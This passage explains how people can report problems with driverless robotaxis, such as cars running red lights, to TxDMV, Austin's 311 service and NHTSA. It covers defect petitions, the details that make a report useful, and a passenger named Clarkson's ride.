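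TxDMV opened a public complaint process on 2 June 2026 for "serious public safety concerns" (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026), so it is better suited to reports of a car running red lights than of one stopping round the corner from the pickup point. Police and the public can also use the system to check whether a company has an authorisation (TxDMV, 2026). People in Austin can report less serious problems with driverless cars to the city's 311 service.

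NHTSA takes complaints on its website and through its Vehicle Safety Hotline, 1-888-327-4236, which NHTSA (2026) also gives to owners in recall notices. It looks for patterns in complaints and doesn't normally investigate each one. A single report can still be useful, since the red-light inquiry into 2.9 million cars began with only 18 complaints about signals.

Anyone who wants a formal answer from NHTSA can file a defect petition, as the person worried about school zones did. NHTSA must grant or deny a petition, but it can leave an ordinary complaint on file indefinitely. A petition takes more work, and it is more convincing if it describes several incidents.

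A useful report gives the date and time, the junction, the direction of travel, the car's number plate and whether the light was already red when the front of the car crossed the line. The trip receipt in the app should help with the first few details. Video helps most, provided it shows the signal and the stop line together. A useful report also includes which control the passenger used to try to stop the car and what happened next, which is missing from every account of Clarkson's ride.

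It is not known whether Clarkson complained to either agency. If he did, NHTSA could ask Tesla for the car's records, as it has for the crashes in the red-light inquiry.
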